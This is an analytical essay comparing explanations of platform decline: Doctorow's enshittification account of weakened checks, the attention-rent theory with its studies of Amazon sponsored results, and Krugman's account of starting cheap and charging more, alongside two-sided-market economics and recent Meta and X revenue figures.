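**Regulation.** Five large firms can agree on what to ask a parliament for, which hundreds of small firms can't, and they have the money to lobby for it. By Doctorow's account, IBM spent more on outside lawyers in each year of the US government's antitrust case against it, from 1969 to 1982, than the Justice Department's antitrust division spent on all its cases. His European example is Ireland, where Google and Facebook have their EU headquarters. He says its data regulator handles fewer than 20 major cases a year, compared with more than 500 in Germany. His claim that European privacy law has left the two companies unscathed goes too far, since Ireland fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion in May 2023.

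**Self-help.** Users can change software themselves or install something a stranger wrote to change it. Doctorow imagines a meeting where someone proposes making the ads 20% more invasive to earn 2% more per user. Someone else points out that a fifth of users would respond by installing an ad-blocker. If the site earns $1 from each of 100 users, the plan brings in $102 if nobody reacts and $81.60 if 20 people block the ads. Two people blocking them would be enough to wipe out the gain.

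Inside an app, the objection mostly disappears because of a copyright law. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Its obvious target was DVD copying, but an app is also a copyrighted work and usually comes encrypted, so anyone who wants to strip out its ads has to break the lock first. Doctorow gives the maximum penalty for a first offence as five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. The criminal penalties apply only to people who act wilfully and for commercial or financial gain, which would still cover most companies selling a blocker. The EU adopted a similar rule in 2001.

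The law protects the lock even when nobody's copyright is at risk. Audible, which Amazon owns, sells audiobooks only with Amazon's lock on them. Doctorow would break the law if he gave his listeners a tool to unlock an audiobook he wrote, read aloud and paid to produce. He made the same argument about printers in a 2026 lecture, according to the Tanner Humanities Center's account, because a chip in the cartridge keeps out cheaper ink.

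Doctorow says half of web users block ads and no app users do. The app figure must be slightly above zero, because some people filter their phone's whole internet connection, but the difference gives companies a good reason to push people from the website to the app. In the app, a company can consider making its ads twice as obnoxious for a 10% gain.

Doctorow thinks workers were the last check on platforms to fail. Skilled programmers were scarce, so an engineer who refused to make a product worse could quit and easily find another job. Companies had also recruited these people with talk of a mission, and some of them believed it. In Doctorow's view, this check ended with mass layoffs, such as Google's dismissal of 12,000 people in January 2023, six months after a share buyback that he says would have covered their salaries for 27 years.

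### The same managers, with fewer limits

Doctorow insists that managers have not become greedier. "The executives weren't better. They were constrained," he said in Berlin. In the Locus essay, he argues that managers have always turned the knob as far as it would go, and that today "the knobs turn much more freely". In the 2026 interview, he gave Facebook as an example, noting that Zuckerberg ran it when it was good and still runs it.

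Doctorow calls tech bosses "ordinary mediocrities" who have cornered a market. He scorns critics who repeat the companies' boasts about controlling minds. In one experiment, Facebook showed 61 million people a message encouraging them to vote, and about 280,000 more people voted. Doctorow takes this increase of less than half of one per cent as evidence that the company's persuasion is weak.

Doctorow rejects two other explanations because the timing doesn't fit. Cheap borrowing gave companies money to spend on users, but Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all began to decay long before interest rates rose. New leadership doesn't explain Google's decline, since he thinks the company got worse after its founders came back to help with AI.

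Twitter is harder for Doctorow to explain. It is one of the four main cases in his 2025 book, with Facebook, Amazon and the iPhone, and it changed abruptly when Elon Musk bought it in 2022. Musk dismissed most of the staff and let the product get worse, and many people expected users to leave and regulators to impose large fines. Karpf, in *The end of optimization*, admits he predicted that Twitter would go bankrupt. Some users left, but the company survived, which fits the claim that little now restrains a platform. But the previous managers had faced nearly the same weak checks and had not gone nearly so far, so the person in charge seems to matter, at least to how fast a platform gets worse.

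Doctorow has also described a pressure that changes over time. In a Harvard talk reported in Larkin's (2026) *Digital life doesn't have to be this way*, he said that investors pay 10 to 20 times annual earnings for shares in a mature company and about twice that for one they expect to keep growing. Many senior employees are paid partly in shares, so they need investors to keep expecting growth. This pressure would be strongest at a company that has run out of new users. It is a reason to squeeze harder even if every check on the company stays as strong as before, but Doctorow doesn't say how much of the decline it explains.

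### What could show him to be wrong

Doctorow's timing argument against interest rates is also a problem for his own list of checks. Governments relaxed competition law in the 1980s and the digital-lock law dates from 1998, so two of the checks had weakened before Facebook existed, yet Facebook was good for years. The layoffs that weakened workers' bargaining power came too late to have caused Facebook's decline. Google's had only just happened when Doctorow published his January 2023 post, which already described Facebook as "terminally enshittified".

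Doctorow can reasonably explain why losing the early checks didn't have an immediate effect. Mergers take years to add up, and the law against breaking digital locks mattered much less until people moved from the open web to apps. Comparing a service's app with its website could test whether self-help, such as ad-blocking, restrains companies. If it does, the app should carry more or worse ads, and the gap should be widest where ad-blocking is most common.

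The stages don't always come in order, even in Doctorow's own telling. In the 2023 post, Facebook courts publishers, cuts off their traffic, and only then offers advertisers a bargain. In the 2024 lecture, it courts both groups at once and later squeezes both at once. In Amazon's second stage, as NPR reports it from the book, the company pays suppliers full price and sells their goods to shoppers below cost, which is generous to suppliers but not at shoppers' expense. A company that boosts sports videos this year and astrology videos next year is in the second stage with one group of creators and the third with another. These cases still fit a looser version of the idea, in which platforms court each group while they need it and squeeze it once it can't leave, but that version gives up the neat sequence that made the idea famous.

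A more serious problem is that very different outcomes can all seem to confirm the theory. If users stay, they are locked in. If they leave, the company has squeezed too hard. If the feed improves for someone, the company is luring that person back. The 2025 book also drops the idea that the platform dies, which Krugman, in *The General Theory of Enshittification*, suspects was wishful thinking. Platforms instead live on as what Brooker calls the "undead", so their survival no longer counts against the theory.

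The same difficulty weakens one of the main replies to Doctorow, that people complain about platforms they actually like. 404 Media reports this argument from a writer named Thelot, under a headline crediting it to the venture capital firm a16z. Thelot suggests that the user may have changed rather than the platform, and that a 55-year-old has no business watching Reels. Several platforms do have more users and higher profits than ever, but lock-in would produce the same figures, so they can't show whether people like the platforms.

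Another problem is the choice of cases, since all four of the book's main examples are platforms that Doctorow thinks got worse. Brooker remarks that a reader could add a dozen more, which is probably right, but a list of declining platforms can't show that weak checks caused the decline. To show that, Doctorow would need to examine powerful platforms that didn't squeeze, or closely watched ones that did. For example, Google cut the ads on its mobile search pages by about half in the early 2010s, when competition law was already weak by Doctorow's own dating.

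Doctorow's best example of a platform that users can easily leave is Mastodon, a social network made up of many independently run servers. When a volunteer decided to close a server with 12,000 users, those users could move to another and take their contact lists with them. But a volunteer has no shareholders, so this example doesn't show whether easy exit restrains a company that wants to make money.

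Some of the examples don't fit at all. In the 2026 interview, Doctorow describes how Sonos, which makes wireless speakers, rushed out new software to support its headphones and broke the speakers people already owned. No business customer gained from this.

Doctorow is more convincing when he argues that paying doesn't protect people. In a 2025 talk covered by LWN, he objected that the saying "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product" blames users and makes Apple look virtuous for charging money. Apple let iPhone owners stop other companies' apps from tracking them, but he says it then began collecting the same data for its own advertising business, with no way to turn that off. In the 2026 interview, he said instead that you are the product whenever a company can get away with treating you as one.

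People also ask Doctorow whether enshittification is just a rude word for capitalism. He answers with the economist Yanis Varoufakis's distinction between profit, which comes from doing something, and rent, which comes from owning something that other people need. If a better café opens across the street, the old café's owner may go out of business, but the landlord now has an empty shop on a more desirable street. Doctorow counts Apple as a landlord because it takes up to thirty cents of each dollar that people spend inside apps, whoever made the app.

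## The attention-rent view that controlling ranking is market power

Varoufakis compares platforms to landlords, who collect rent because they own buildings. For the comparison to hold, a free search engine must own something that other people need just as badly. Tim O'Reilly, who founded the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, and the economists Ilan Strauss and Mariana Mazzucato think it is control over what people see first. In *Algorithmic attention rents* (2024), they argue that this control is a form of market power, and that regulators overlook it because they look for high prices, while users of these services often pay nothing.

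### Why people trust the top of the list

The argument starts from the economist Herbert Simon's 1971 observation that an abundance of information makes attention scarce. Simon also thought that people usually settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one, which he called satisficing. Someone who searches Amazon for "baby wipes" won't compare hundreds of packets, and clicking near the top saves effort.

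Clicking the top results used to be a sensible habit, because companies worked hard to put the best results there. Google patented a method that treats a click as a success if the person doesn't come back to try another result. O'Reilly and colleagues cite a study of four million Google results pages in which more than 54% of clicks went to the first three organic results and only 0.63% of people went on to the second page.

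Once people choose which results to click by their position, a company can sell the best positions to advertisers. Ads there get clicks partly because people assume the software chose them on merit. *Sponsored is the New Organic* (Dash, Ghosh et al., 2024) cites a survey in which almost half of Amazon's customers couldn't tell sponsored results from organic ones.

Users might leave if the results get worse. Doctorow argues that lock-in keeps them, and O'Reilly and colleagues add another reason they stay. Good ranking is difficult and expensive, so the market leader is often well ahead of its rivals. Suppose a company's results are worth 34 to a user and the best rival's are worth 20. The company can let its results fall to just above 20 and keep the user, even if the user can switch freely.

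Dash and colleagues reproduce the top of an Amazon page for "baby wipes", where the first four results are ads. One ad is for a product that was also the second organic result, so its seller was paying to move up from a place it had already earned. A packet from Pampers appears in the second row but would have been in the first without the ads, and its seller would also have to buy an ad to get back there.

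### Two rents and a fair return

O'Reilly's *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* defines an economic rent as income above a competitive rate that someone collects through an advantage in ownership, information or power. An attention rent is what users lose when a platform shows them something worse than the best it could have shown them, because the worse thing makes the platform money. The money rent is what the platform then earns above a competitive return by charging sellers and advertisers for that placement.

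Without ads, the four-slot page was worth 34 to the user. With three ads it was worth 16, so the attention rent was 18. The ads earned the platform 12. If the service costs 6 to run, including a normal return for investors, the money rent is the remaining 6.

O'Reilly and colleagues define the attention rent in two ways. The first counts any departure from the best ranking the platform could produce, which gives 18 here. The second counts only the attention taken beyond what the platform needs for a normal return. A single ad would have covered the cost of 6 and taken 4 from the user, so the rent is 14. The second definition fits the rest of their argument better, since they accept that someone has to pay for a free service. But to apply it, an outsider has to know the platform's costs and decide what a normal return is, which they admit is always difficult, especially in a new industry.

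Following the economist Joseph Schumpeter, they think a company that invents something better deserves unusually high profits until others catch up. They object when growth slows and the company tries to keep its profits rising by other means. The warning sign they suggest is profit per user that keeps climbing after the number of users has levelled off, with no fall in costs and no matching benefit to anyone else. Their account therefore indicates when the problem is likely to start, something Doctorow's four checks don't do.

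Proponents of the attention-rent view also need a new test for dominance, because a free service has no price to raise. Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato, in *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, say a platform is dominant when it can "disregard the full information content of its ecosystem and still profit", that is, when it can profitably ignore what it knows about which products suit a shopper. Strauss (2024), in *Can advertising on Amazon create harms?*, quotes an opponent, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, who argues that online shoppers can reach another site with a mouse click. He thinks monopoly isn't realistic where buyers can switch so easily. Much of this disagreement is about whether shoppers actually look at other sites.

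### The Amazon study

Rock, Strauss and colleagues, including O'Reilly and Mazzucato, examined this on Amazon in *Behind the Clicks* (2023). They used the results of more than 2,000 searches, and the three products shoppers clicked most for each, to study how clicks varied with price, relevance and position on the page. They measured relevance by a product's rank in Amazon's own organic results.

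A product's position on the page was harder to measure, because Amazon shows products in a grid and it isn't obvious whether shoppers read across or down. The team estimated how likely a shopper was to look at and click on each position, and called the result "attention share". They assumed that Amazon had made a similar estimate.

Ads typically filled four of the top five spots, and 78% of the most-clicked listings were in the first two rows. The products in the most-clicked ads cost $19.30 on average, 17% more than their organic counterparts at $16.50, and had an average organic rank of 4, compared with 3 for the organic listings. One of the ten least relevant products in the most prominent position was as likely to be clicked as one of the five most relevant in an average position. Within the top five spots, neither a higher price nor lower relevance significantly affected clicks, though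 the team later described this more cautiously as reduced sensitivity. Buying an ad moved a product up by a median of 17 places.

O'Reilly and colleagues describe the ads as "one-third less relevant", but that is the difference between ranks 3 and 4, a single place on a page of about 60 products. They also report that 95% of the most-clicked ads duplicated an ordinary listing for the same product, so most people who clicked on those ads were looking at something Amazon also listed for free. The study is better evidence that sellers pay for visibility they already had than that shoppers end up with poor products, although the higher prices suggest some cost to shoppers.

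### Position, quality and purchases

*Behind the Clicks* found a correlation between prominence and clicks, but prominent products may get more clicks partly because they are better, since Amazon tries to put things people want near the top. The researchers could compare price, ratings and organic rank, but Amazon's software also uses signals that outsiders can't see.

One way around this is to follow the same product as its ranking changes. Yu (2024), in *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising*, collected Amazon's results for several thousand popular search terms six times a day over two months in 2022, more than a million searches in all. Yu compared daily changes in each product's organic ranking with its sales, allowing for demand carrying over from one day to the next, and found that position affected sales.

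This also helps with a second weakness of the click study, that people can click on the first product and buy the fifth. Yu estimated sales from Amazon's public sales rankings and checked the estimates against one seller's exact records for several hundred products. Using data separate from that in *Behind the Clicks*, Yu also found that products in the top ads cost 16% more than their organic counterparts, very close to that study's 17%.

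Dash and colleagues report a wider gap. They ran 4,800 automated searches on Amazon's sites in the United States, India, Germany and France. Nearly 30% of the results were ads, and about 85% of searches showed at least one ad before the first organic result. They say that in more than half of cases the top ads cost at least 50% more than the top organic results. That looks too high for the United States. In their main US sample, the top ads were more expensive in 71% of cases but at least 20% more expensive in 81%, which is possible only if the second figure excludes searches where ads were cheaper. If so, the top US ads were at least 50% more expensive in about 45% of cases. The top ads had lower customer ratings than the top organic results in 43.5% of cases in the United States and 47.3% in India, but in 57.3% in Germany and 59.9% in France.

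Almost half of the top ads Dash and colleagues found were for products that didn't appear in the first three pages of organic results. This seems to conflict with the 95% of duplicates in *Behind the Clicks*, but that figure covers only the ads people clicked on most, while Dash and colleagues counted every ad above the first organic result. Shoppers may be skipping the irrelevant ads, which would mean they trust the top of the page less blindly than the theory assumes. The method may also explain part of the gap, because the automated searches used a private browser, so Amazon had less information to tailor the ads with.

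### When ads help shoppers

Organic ranking relies heavily on past clicks and sales, which puts good new products at a disadvantage that ads may help them overcome. Yu found that ads gave less established products more visibility than organic results in similar positions did. However, about half of the top ads in the four-country study were for products with more than 1,000 ratings, while the median product on the US site had 57. Both findings can be true if advertised products are better known than most products on Amazon but less well known than the ones they displace.

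Yu then built a model of shoppers, sellers and Amazon to estimate what would happen if organic results replaced all the ads. If Amazon kept its sales commission the same, shoppers' surplus would rise by 12.6% and sellers' profits by 14.1%, while Amazon's revenue would fall by 14.8%. But Amazon would then have a reason to raise its commission, by 4.7 percentage points in the model. That increase would leave shoppers 4.3% and sellers 8.4% worse off than they are with ads.

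Those are averages, and shoppers would still gain in nearly 40% of the markets Yu studied. The best number of ads for both shoppers and sellers was above zero but below the current number, usually 12 on a page of 60. This supports the narrower definition of attention rent, in which some ads are worth showing and the rest are excess.

Yu infers how much people value a product from what they choose, which assumes that they can judge it. This weakness matters for the attention-rent view in particular, because O'Reilly and colleagues argue that people often choose what is at the top without judging it carefully. Yu tried versions that partly relaxed the assumption and got similar results. The model also leaves out personalised ads and the relevance scores that Amazon uses in its auctions, so it may understate how useful the ads are.

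*Online Shopping Insights* (Columbia Business School, 2025) reports an experiment at Flipkart, a large online marketplace, that randomly divided about 1.2 million users into three groups and showed them different numbers of ads, from 16% to 26% of results, for eight days. Shoppers' behaviour didn't change, which offers some reassurance about ads. Ads for clothes and shoes did better than organic listings, while ads for electronics did worse. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than a study of clicks, but eight days is too short to detect the slow learning that Google measured over months. The attention-rent theory also predicts unchanged behaviour on a dominant platform, which by definition can add ads without losing much business.

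Amazon's own tests found that slightly fewer customers bought anything when it displayed ads prominently, according to a passage from Brad Stone's book *Amazon Unbound* that O'Reilly and colleagues quote. Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, went ahead anyway, reasoning that the long-term harm would have to be "implausibly large" to outweigh the income. This account is second-hand, but it is close to a direct example of what the theory describes, since Amazon saw that the ads put off some customers and judged that the income would more than make up for it.

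Amazon (2026) says its ads have become more relevant and that the share of ad clicks leading to a sale rose by 24% between 2021 and 2025. It published this figure on the day the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) and 22 states sued it, alleging that it had secretly inflated ad prices. More relevant ads would raise that share, but so would more ads for products that shoppers would have found and bought anyway, and the 95% of duplicates makes this a real possibility. An FTC lawsuit from 2023 accuses Amazon of replacing relevant organic results with ads. The two sides disagree about whether the trial in that case can begin in late March 2027, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

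### Amazon's own brands

A platform can also use its ranking to favour its own products, which regulators call self-preferencing. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, tested the effect of Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics. In 2023 they recruited regular Amazon customers to install a browser extension. The extension hid Amazon's brands for one random group, the same number of random products for another, and nothing for a third. Each of the 1,579 people in the main sample chose products from six categories, and one in three then received something from their own list, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

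People who couldn't see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices and star ratings but fewer reviews. They didn't search for longer or visit other shops more often. This fits the first step of the attention-rent argument, because people chose from what they were shown, but it also fits a market with plenty of good substitutes. About 28% of the products people chose were sponsored, counting those that appeared both as an ad and in the organic results, so shoppers don't only click on ads.

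The findings on shoppers' welfare are less favourable to the theory. In the team's model, removing Amazon's brands cost shoppers about 17 cents per search, or 5.4% of their surplus. Moving the brands down to the positions their features or average appeal would justify also left shoppers slightly worse off, because some people like these brands and benefit from finding them quickly. So a platform can favour its own products without harming users overall, at least in the short run and for household goods like batteries and paper towels. Amazon's brands made up only 2.5% of the participants' past purchases, and the study covered only people who shop on a computer. Fradkin was working at Amazon by August 2025, after the team had finished the research.

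### Problems with the yardstick

All these measurements of attention rent treat the organic ranking as the platform's best effort. But ads can change this ranking, which Strauss calls the constant against which competition takes place. Amazon uses clicks to rank products, and ads attract clicks. Dash and colleagues cite the FTC's claim that in Amazon's own experiments, advertised products were 46 times more likely to be clicked than others. A product advertised for a year may rank well partly because of its ads, so comparing its paid and organic positions would make the ads look harmless. O'Reilly and colleagues suspect that sellers who stop advertising may also slip down the organic ranking, which Amazon denies.

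A company could also alter the organic ranking itself, as Brin and Page feared, and comparing ads with organic results would not reveal this. Departing from the organic ranking is not always a loss, because Yu found that the ranking matched shoppers' preferences only moderately well in most markets.

As another test, O'Reilly and colleagues suggest comparing a dominant platform's organic results with those of a rival under more competitive pressure, such as Amazon's with Google Shopping's. This would detect a corrupted ranking, but it needs a lot of data and an independent way to judge quality.

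The theory is even harder to apply to feeds. A search for baby wipes has better and worse answers, but someone scrolling through TikTok may only want entertainment, and a feed that holds their attention could be just what they came for. O'Reilly and colleagues say they haven't measured attention rents on social media, and the evidence for the theory so far comes mostly from shopping.

### A number for Doctorow's story

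Doctorow took up the idea in *Big Tech's "attention rents"* (2023), writing that "Enshittification comes out of the barrel of an algorithm." The two accounts are compatible, but they describe different users. Doctorow's Facebook user hates the service and stays because of friends, while O'Reilly's Amazon shopper may be content and unaware that a cheaper product was one row down. Making it easier to leave would help the first user much more than the second.

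The theory also makes Doctorow's account easier to measure. An attention rent is, in principle, the gap between what a platform's own software ranks highest and what people actually see, and outsiders can already estimate parts of it. One research firm found in 2022 that only 4 of the first 20 products in a typical Amazon search were organic. If the number had been, for example, 16 a decade earlier, repeated counts would show when it fell, and anyone could compare the drop with Amazon's profits.

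But outsiders can usually get data for only one point in time. In a study of 1.4 billion searches by 28 million people in the UK, organic results received 94% of clicks on Google in 2011 and ads received 6%. O'Reilly and colleagues have no comparable figures for other countries or later years, though Google can count these clicks. They want the law to make large platforms publish such numbers every quarter.

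## The ordinary-pricing view that platforms start cheap and then charge more

Doctorow traces the squeeze to weak checks on companies, and O'Reilly's group traces it to too much control over attention. The economist Paul Krugman thinks it would happen anyway. In July 2025 he argued that Doctorow's analysis is brilliant but too narrow, because the same logic applies to any business with network effects. Such a business does best by giving customers a very good deal while it builds a base, and then charging them more, serving them worse, or both. The first half of this strategy was already known as penetration pricing.

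Krugman's examples extend beyond social networks to Uber, Amazon and, he is "pretty sure", the rise and fall of Peak TV, the boom in expensive television series. He agrees with Doctorow about motives. Krugman says the people who ran these companies "were never nice guys", though users like to imagine that they were good people who were later corrupted.

His account also explains the timing better than Doctorow's. If Krugman is right, Facebook treated its users well for years because it was still growing. He thinks such stories have spread because network effects became more common once nearly everyone was online. On this view, we would expect a company to start squeezing when its growth slows, whatever the law is.

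### Two years of prices

Krugman wrote a small mathematical model to check his reasoning. In the model, quality is fixed and the company can change only its price. It keeps the price low while its customer base grows, then raises the price in a single jump. After that the customer base stops growing but doesn't collapse. Krugman thinks real companies may raise prices more slowly so that customers don't notice, though he was struck by how suddenly Uber became profitable.

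In a hypothetical two-year example, a company with no costs can charge each customer 2 in the first year and win 100 customers, or charge 8 and win only 40. In the second year it charges 8 either way and keeps all its customers. Starting cheap earns it 1,000 over the two years, compared with 640 if it charges 8 from the start.

| First-year price | Year one | Year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 × 2 = 200 | 100 × 8 = 800 | 1,000 |
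| 8 | 40 × 8 = 320 | 40 × 8 = 320 | 640 |

Starting cheap leaves the company plenty of room for error. It could give the service away in year one and still earn 800, or lose 44 of its 100 customers when the price goes up and still come out slightly ahead.

Starting cheap is the better plan only if investors value money in the second period at a quarter or more of money in the first. Investors aren't that impatient over one year, but one who wants a return of 15% a year values money due in ten years at about a quarter of its face value. So the cost of borrowing could affect how long a company stays generous, even if, as Doctorow says, it can't explain when the big platforms began to decay.

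Leaving out costs also makes the cheap start look better than it is. If serving each customer costs the company 3 a year, both plans earn 400, and if it costs more, starting at 8 is better. This may be why starting cheap and then charging more is so common in software, where serving one more user costs almost nothing. A taxi service with the same plan has to wait longer to recover its losses.

The example assumes that everyone stays at a price of 8, but whether the price rise harms them depends on why they stay. Suppose the service is worth 3 to a customer in the first year, when few of her friends use it, and 10 in the second, when most of them do. She gains 1 in the first year and 2 in the second, so she is better off despite the higher price. Now suppose the service is worth 3 in both years, but leaving would mean losing contacts and photographs worth 6 to her. She gains 1 in the first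 year and loses 5 in the second, and stays because leaving would be worse. The company's income is the same in both cases, so a price rise alone doesn't show whether customers were squeezed.

### Which side pays

Krugman's model has only one kind of customer, so it can't produce Doctorow's sequence, in which the company starts treating users worse first and business customers worse later. To model both groups, economists use the theory of two-sided markets, which Jean-Charles Rochet, Jean Tirole and Mark Armstrong, among others, developed in the early 2000s.

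*Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2005) defines a market as two-sided only if the amount of business done depends on how the platform divides its total charge between the two groups it serves, as well as on the total. In most markets the division makes no difference. If a government moved a sales tax from the shop to the customer, the shop could lower its price by the same amount and nobody would be better or worse off. A gym and a Facebook user can't undo Facebook's division in this way, because the gym has no practical way to pay someone a fraction of a cent for looking at an ad.

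In the next table, also invented, the platform always collects 3 cents in total for each ad that someone sees.

| User pays | Advertiser pays | Users | Ads each user sees | Platform's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 2 cents | 40 | 24 | $28.80 |
| nothing | 3 cents | 100 | 20 | $60.00 |
| receives 1 cent | 4 cents | 110 | 14 | $46.20 |

In this example, charging users one cent drives 60 of them away, while paying them a cent attracts only 10 more. Advertisers react less to the first change in their price, so the platform earns most by letting users in free and charging only advertisers. If advertisers had been harder to attract, the best split of charges would have been different.

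Rochet and Tirole's examples follow this pattern. American Express charges shops a fee on each purchase but charges the cardholder nothing, and sometimes rewards the cardholder with air miles. Rochet and Tirole observe that companies often make little money, or even lose money, on one side and recover their costs from the other.

The group that is harder to attract gets the better terms, and which group that is can change. So Facebook isn't being generous when it is free to users or abusive when it charges advertisers. Belleflamme's *“Enshittification”, Explained*, a platform economist's reply to Doctorow, gives the example of ride-hailing apps that paid drivers bonuses, cut them once enough drivers were locked in, and then focused on passengers. Belleflamme accepts that Doctorow is right about the changing treatment of each group, but doesn't think it always amounts to abuse. He also doubts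 that a platform could ever take back *all* the value, as the famous summary has it. Users and business customers create much of that value for each other, so if too many leave, the company has less to take.

The theory explains who pays better than it explains whether they pay too much. Rochet and Tirole take from earlier work the idea that market power is less likely to distort how a price is divided between the two sides of a platform than to distort its overall level. A monopolist and a struggling start-up might both charge users nothing, so a price of zero is not evidence for or against market power.

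### Ads as the price of free media

Broadcasters were showing viewers ads instead of charging them long before Facebook existed. *Market Provision of Broadcasting* (Anderson and Coate, 2005) models two television channels that are free to watch. Each ad makes watching less enjoyable, and viewers choose the channel they enjoy more, ads included. The channels sell ad space to companies with new products, some more likely to appeal to viewers than others.

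An advertiser has no reason of its own to care that its ad annoys people. Anderson and Coate point out that the price of the ad can act as a corrective tax, like a charge on a factory for its smoke. If the price equals the value of the harm to viewers, advertisers buy only the ads that are worth more to them than that harm. But the broadcaster sets the price that earns it the most, which may be higher or lower than the value of the harm.

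In a simplified case, one broadcaster serves viewers who have nowhere else to go. For each viewer, the first ad is worth 10 cents to the company that buys it, the second 8, the third 6, the fourth 4 and the fifth 2. The broadcaster charges every advertiser the same price, so it has to charge 6 cents each to sell three ads and 4 cents each to sell four. Its income per viewer is 10 cents with one ad, 16 with two, 18 with three, 16 with four and 10 with five, so it shows three.

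- If each ad costs the viewer 1 cent of annoyance, all five ads are worth showing, and the broadcaster shows too few. It holds ads back to keep their price up.
- If each ad costs the viewer 7 cents, only the first two are worth showing, and three is too many.
- At 5 cents, three happens to be right.

"Right" here means the largest total value for advertisers and viewers together. Viewers in this example would always prefer fewer ads, as long as the programme stayed on the air. Shifting value from viewers to advertisers can therefore raise the total, even though it is still the second stage of enshittification in the narrow sense. Economists can be correct that a feed's ad load is efficient while critics are correct that its users lost by it.

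Anderson and Coate call two of their results surprising. Letting broadcasters charge viewers can make society worse off, and letting one company own both channels can make it better off. In the example, the second could happen if ads barely annoy anyone. Two channels competing for viewers might each cut their ads to one or two, even further below the best number of five, and a single owner would restore some of those ads. In *Market Provision of Public Goods*, an earlier version of the paper, they also noted that the market comes close to the best outcome under some conditions.

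Actual ad loads varied widely. Anderson and Coate report that American network shows carried about 9 to 15 minutes of commercials per prime-time hour in November 1999. Private channels were allowed an average of 7 minutes an hour in Britain and 6 in France. The American broadcasters' association had limited commercials through its own code, with the regulator's tacit approval, until the arrangement conflicted with antitrust law in 1981.

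Anderson and Coate's model fits social networks poorly in one respect. Its viewers know how many ads each channel carries and can switch channels freely, so nobody is locked in. The model also assumes that viewers gain nothing from the products they discover, though Anderson and Coate report that adding such gains doesn't change their main conclusions.

### The case that nothing is wrong

A defender of the platforms can argue that a later price rise may only recover an earlier loss. Suppose the company in the two-year example spends 5 a year on each customer. A customer who pays 2 in the first year and 8 in the second has paid 10 for a service that cost 10 to provide, so the company has made no profit. On this argument, the second price looks like a squeeze only because investors covered more than half of the cost in the first year and customers came to think of 2 as normal.

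The defender can add that the service may have improved as more people joined, so that 8 in the second year is a better bargain than 2 in the first. Investors also lost money on platforms that never caught on, and few would back the next one if the successful ones couldn't make up those losses. Belleflamme argues similarly but more mildly that generous early deals followed by tougher terms can be acceptable if network effects stay strong and the total value keeps growing. He thinks users risk exploitation when the early deal was poor and the platform later takes a lot from them.

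This is a good defence of a price rise until customers have repaid the whole subsidy, which they do by the end of year two. Every further year at 8 brings in 3 more than the service costs. After four years, someone who joined at the start has paid 26 for a service that cost 20. Someone who joins in year three never had the discount and pays too much from the first day. To defend the price of 8 indefinitely, the company would need another reason, such as an improvement that cost money to make.

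Meta (2026) reported an operating margin of 40% for the third quarter of 2025, meaning that 40 cents of each dollar of revenue remained after running costs. Facebook was then 21 years old, and with a margin that high it is hard to argue that Meta is still recovering its early losses. The margin also covers Instagram and Meta's other businesses, and advertisers paid most of the revenue, so it doesn't show by itself that users get a bad deal.

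### A price nobody could look up

The defence also depends on early customers knowing roughly what they were agreeing to. With some older schemes, a careful person could work this out before joining. Columbia House, a record club launched in the United States in the 1950s, offered new members 12 records for a penny if they agreed to buy eight more at the club's regular prices, which were two to three times what shops charged. A member who bought only the minimum got 20 records for what 16 to 24 would have cost in a shop, so whether it was a bargain depended on the club's prices.

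Rochet and Tirole mention razors, whose buyers take the later cost of blades into account. Those buyers can see the price of blades on the same shelf. People who joined Facebook in 2006 could not look up how many ads the feed would carry in 2016, and Facebook had promised not to spy on them. The customer who valued the service at 3 a year and would lose 6 by leaving ended up 4 worse off over the two years, and she would not have joined if she had known.

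Each new member also makes it harder for friends on the network to leave later. People don't consider this effect when they sign up, so members can lock each other in without anyone choosing to.

Doctorow rejects the idea that users tolerate a worse service because they value the platform, according to *How to stop enshttification before it kills the internet*, the introduction to a podcast from the European Corporate Governance Institute. The example of the two customers who both paid 8 supports him only in showing that a content customer and a trapped one can behave in exactly the same way.

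But someone who joins a free service in 2026 has probably watched several others fill up with ads and can expect the same again. If enough people expect it, a new company has to offer more at the start to attract them, and so passes some of its later profit on to users. The later ads probably surprised people who joined the first big platforms more than they will surprise anyone now. Still, users can expect ads more easily than they can guess how many there will be, and a company that hasn't yet decided can't tell them.

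### Do platforms die?

Krugman's model ends in stagnation, and in 2025 he thought this fitted Facebook, whose user base had "plateaued but not crashed". Meta's latest results look healthier than that. Veiga (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that an average of 3.64 billion people a day used at least one of Meta's four main apps in the third quarter of 2026, 3% more than a year earlier. Revenue rose by 26% to $64.6 billion, or nearly $18 per daily user, up from about $14.50 a year earlier. MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026) adds that Meta showed more ads and charged more for them.

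These figures cover Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger together, so Facebook itself could be shrinking while the others grow. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the idea of a dying platform. Income per user is rising about seven times as fast as the number of users, which is roughly what Krugman's account implies for a mature network. This is also close to the warning sign that O'Reilly and colleagues proposed, although theirs concerns profit. Excluding a $9.9 billion legal charge, Meta's operating profit per daily user rose by only about 8%, because its costs also grew quickly.

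X is in much worse shape. Techdirt's *SpaceX’s Earnings Show Elon Wiped Out Two-Thirds Of Twitter’s Ad Business* (2026) cites the accounts of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns X. X's advertising revenue was $367 million in the second quarter of 2026, compared with $426 million a year earlier and $1.08 billion in the second quarter of 2022, the last quarter for which Twitter published results before Musk took over. SpaceX attributes the latest fall to a change of advertising system. Users have been much more loyal than advertisers. Social Media Today found that SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing put X's users at about 550 million, below an earlier figure of 600 million.

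X lost most of its advertising income but kept most of its users, which is awkward for all sides of the debate. In Doctorow's summary, the company squeezes advertisers until the platform dies, but Musk publicly insulted X's advertisers and then sued some of them, which no pricing theory recommends. Krugman sets the case aside, saying he is writing about "enshittification, not Nazification". The figures do fit one point from the two-sided theory. The paying side was easier to lose because an advertiser can move its budget to Instagram in an afternoon, whereas a user has to bring friends along.

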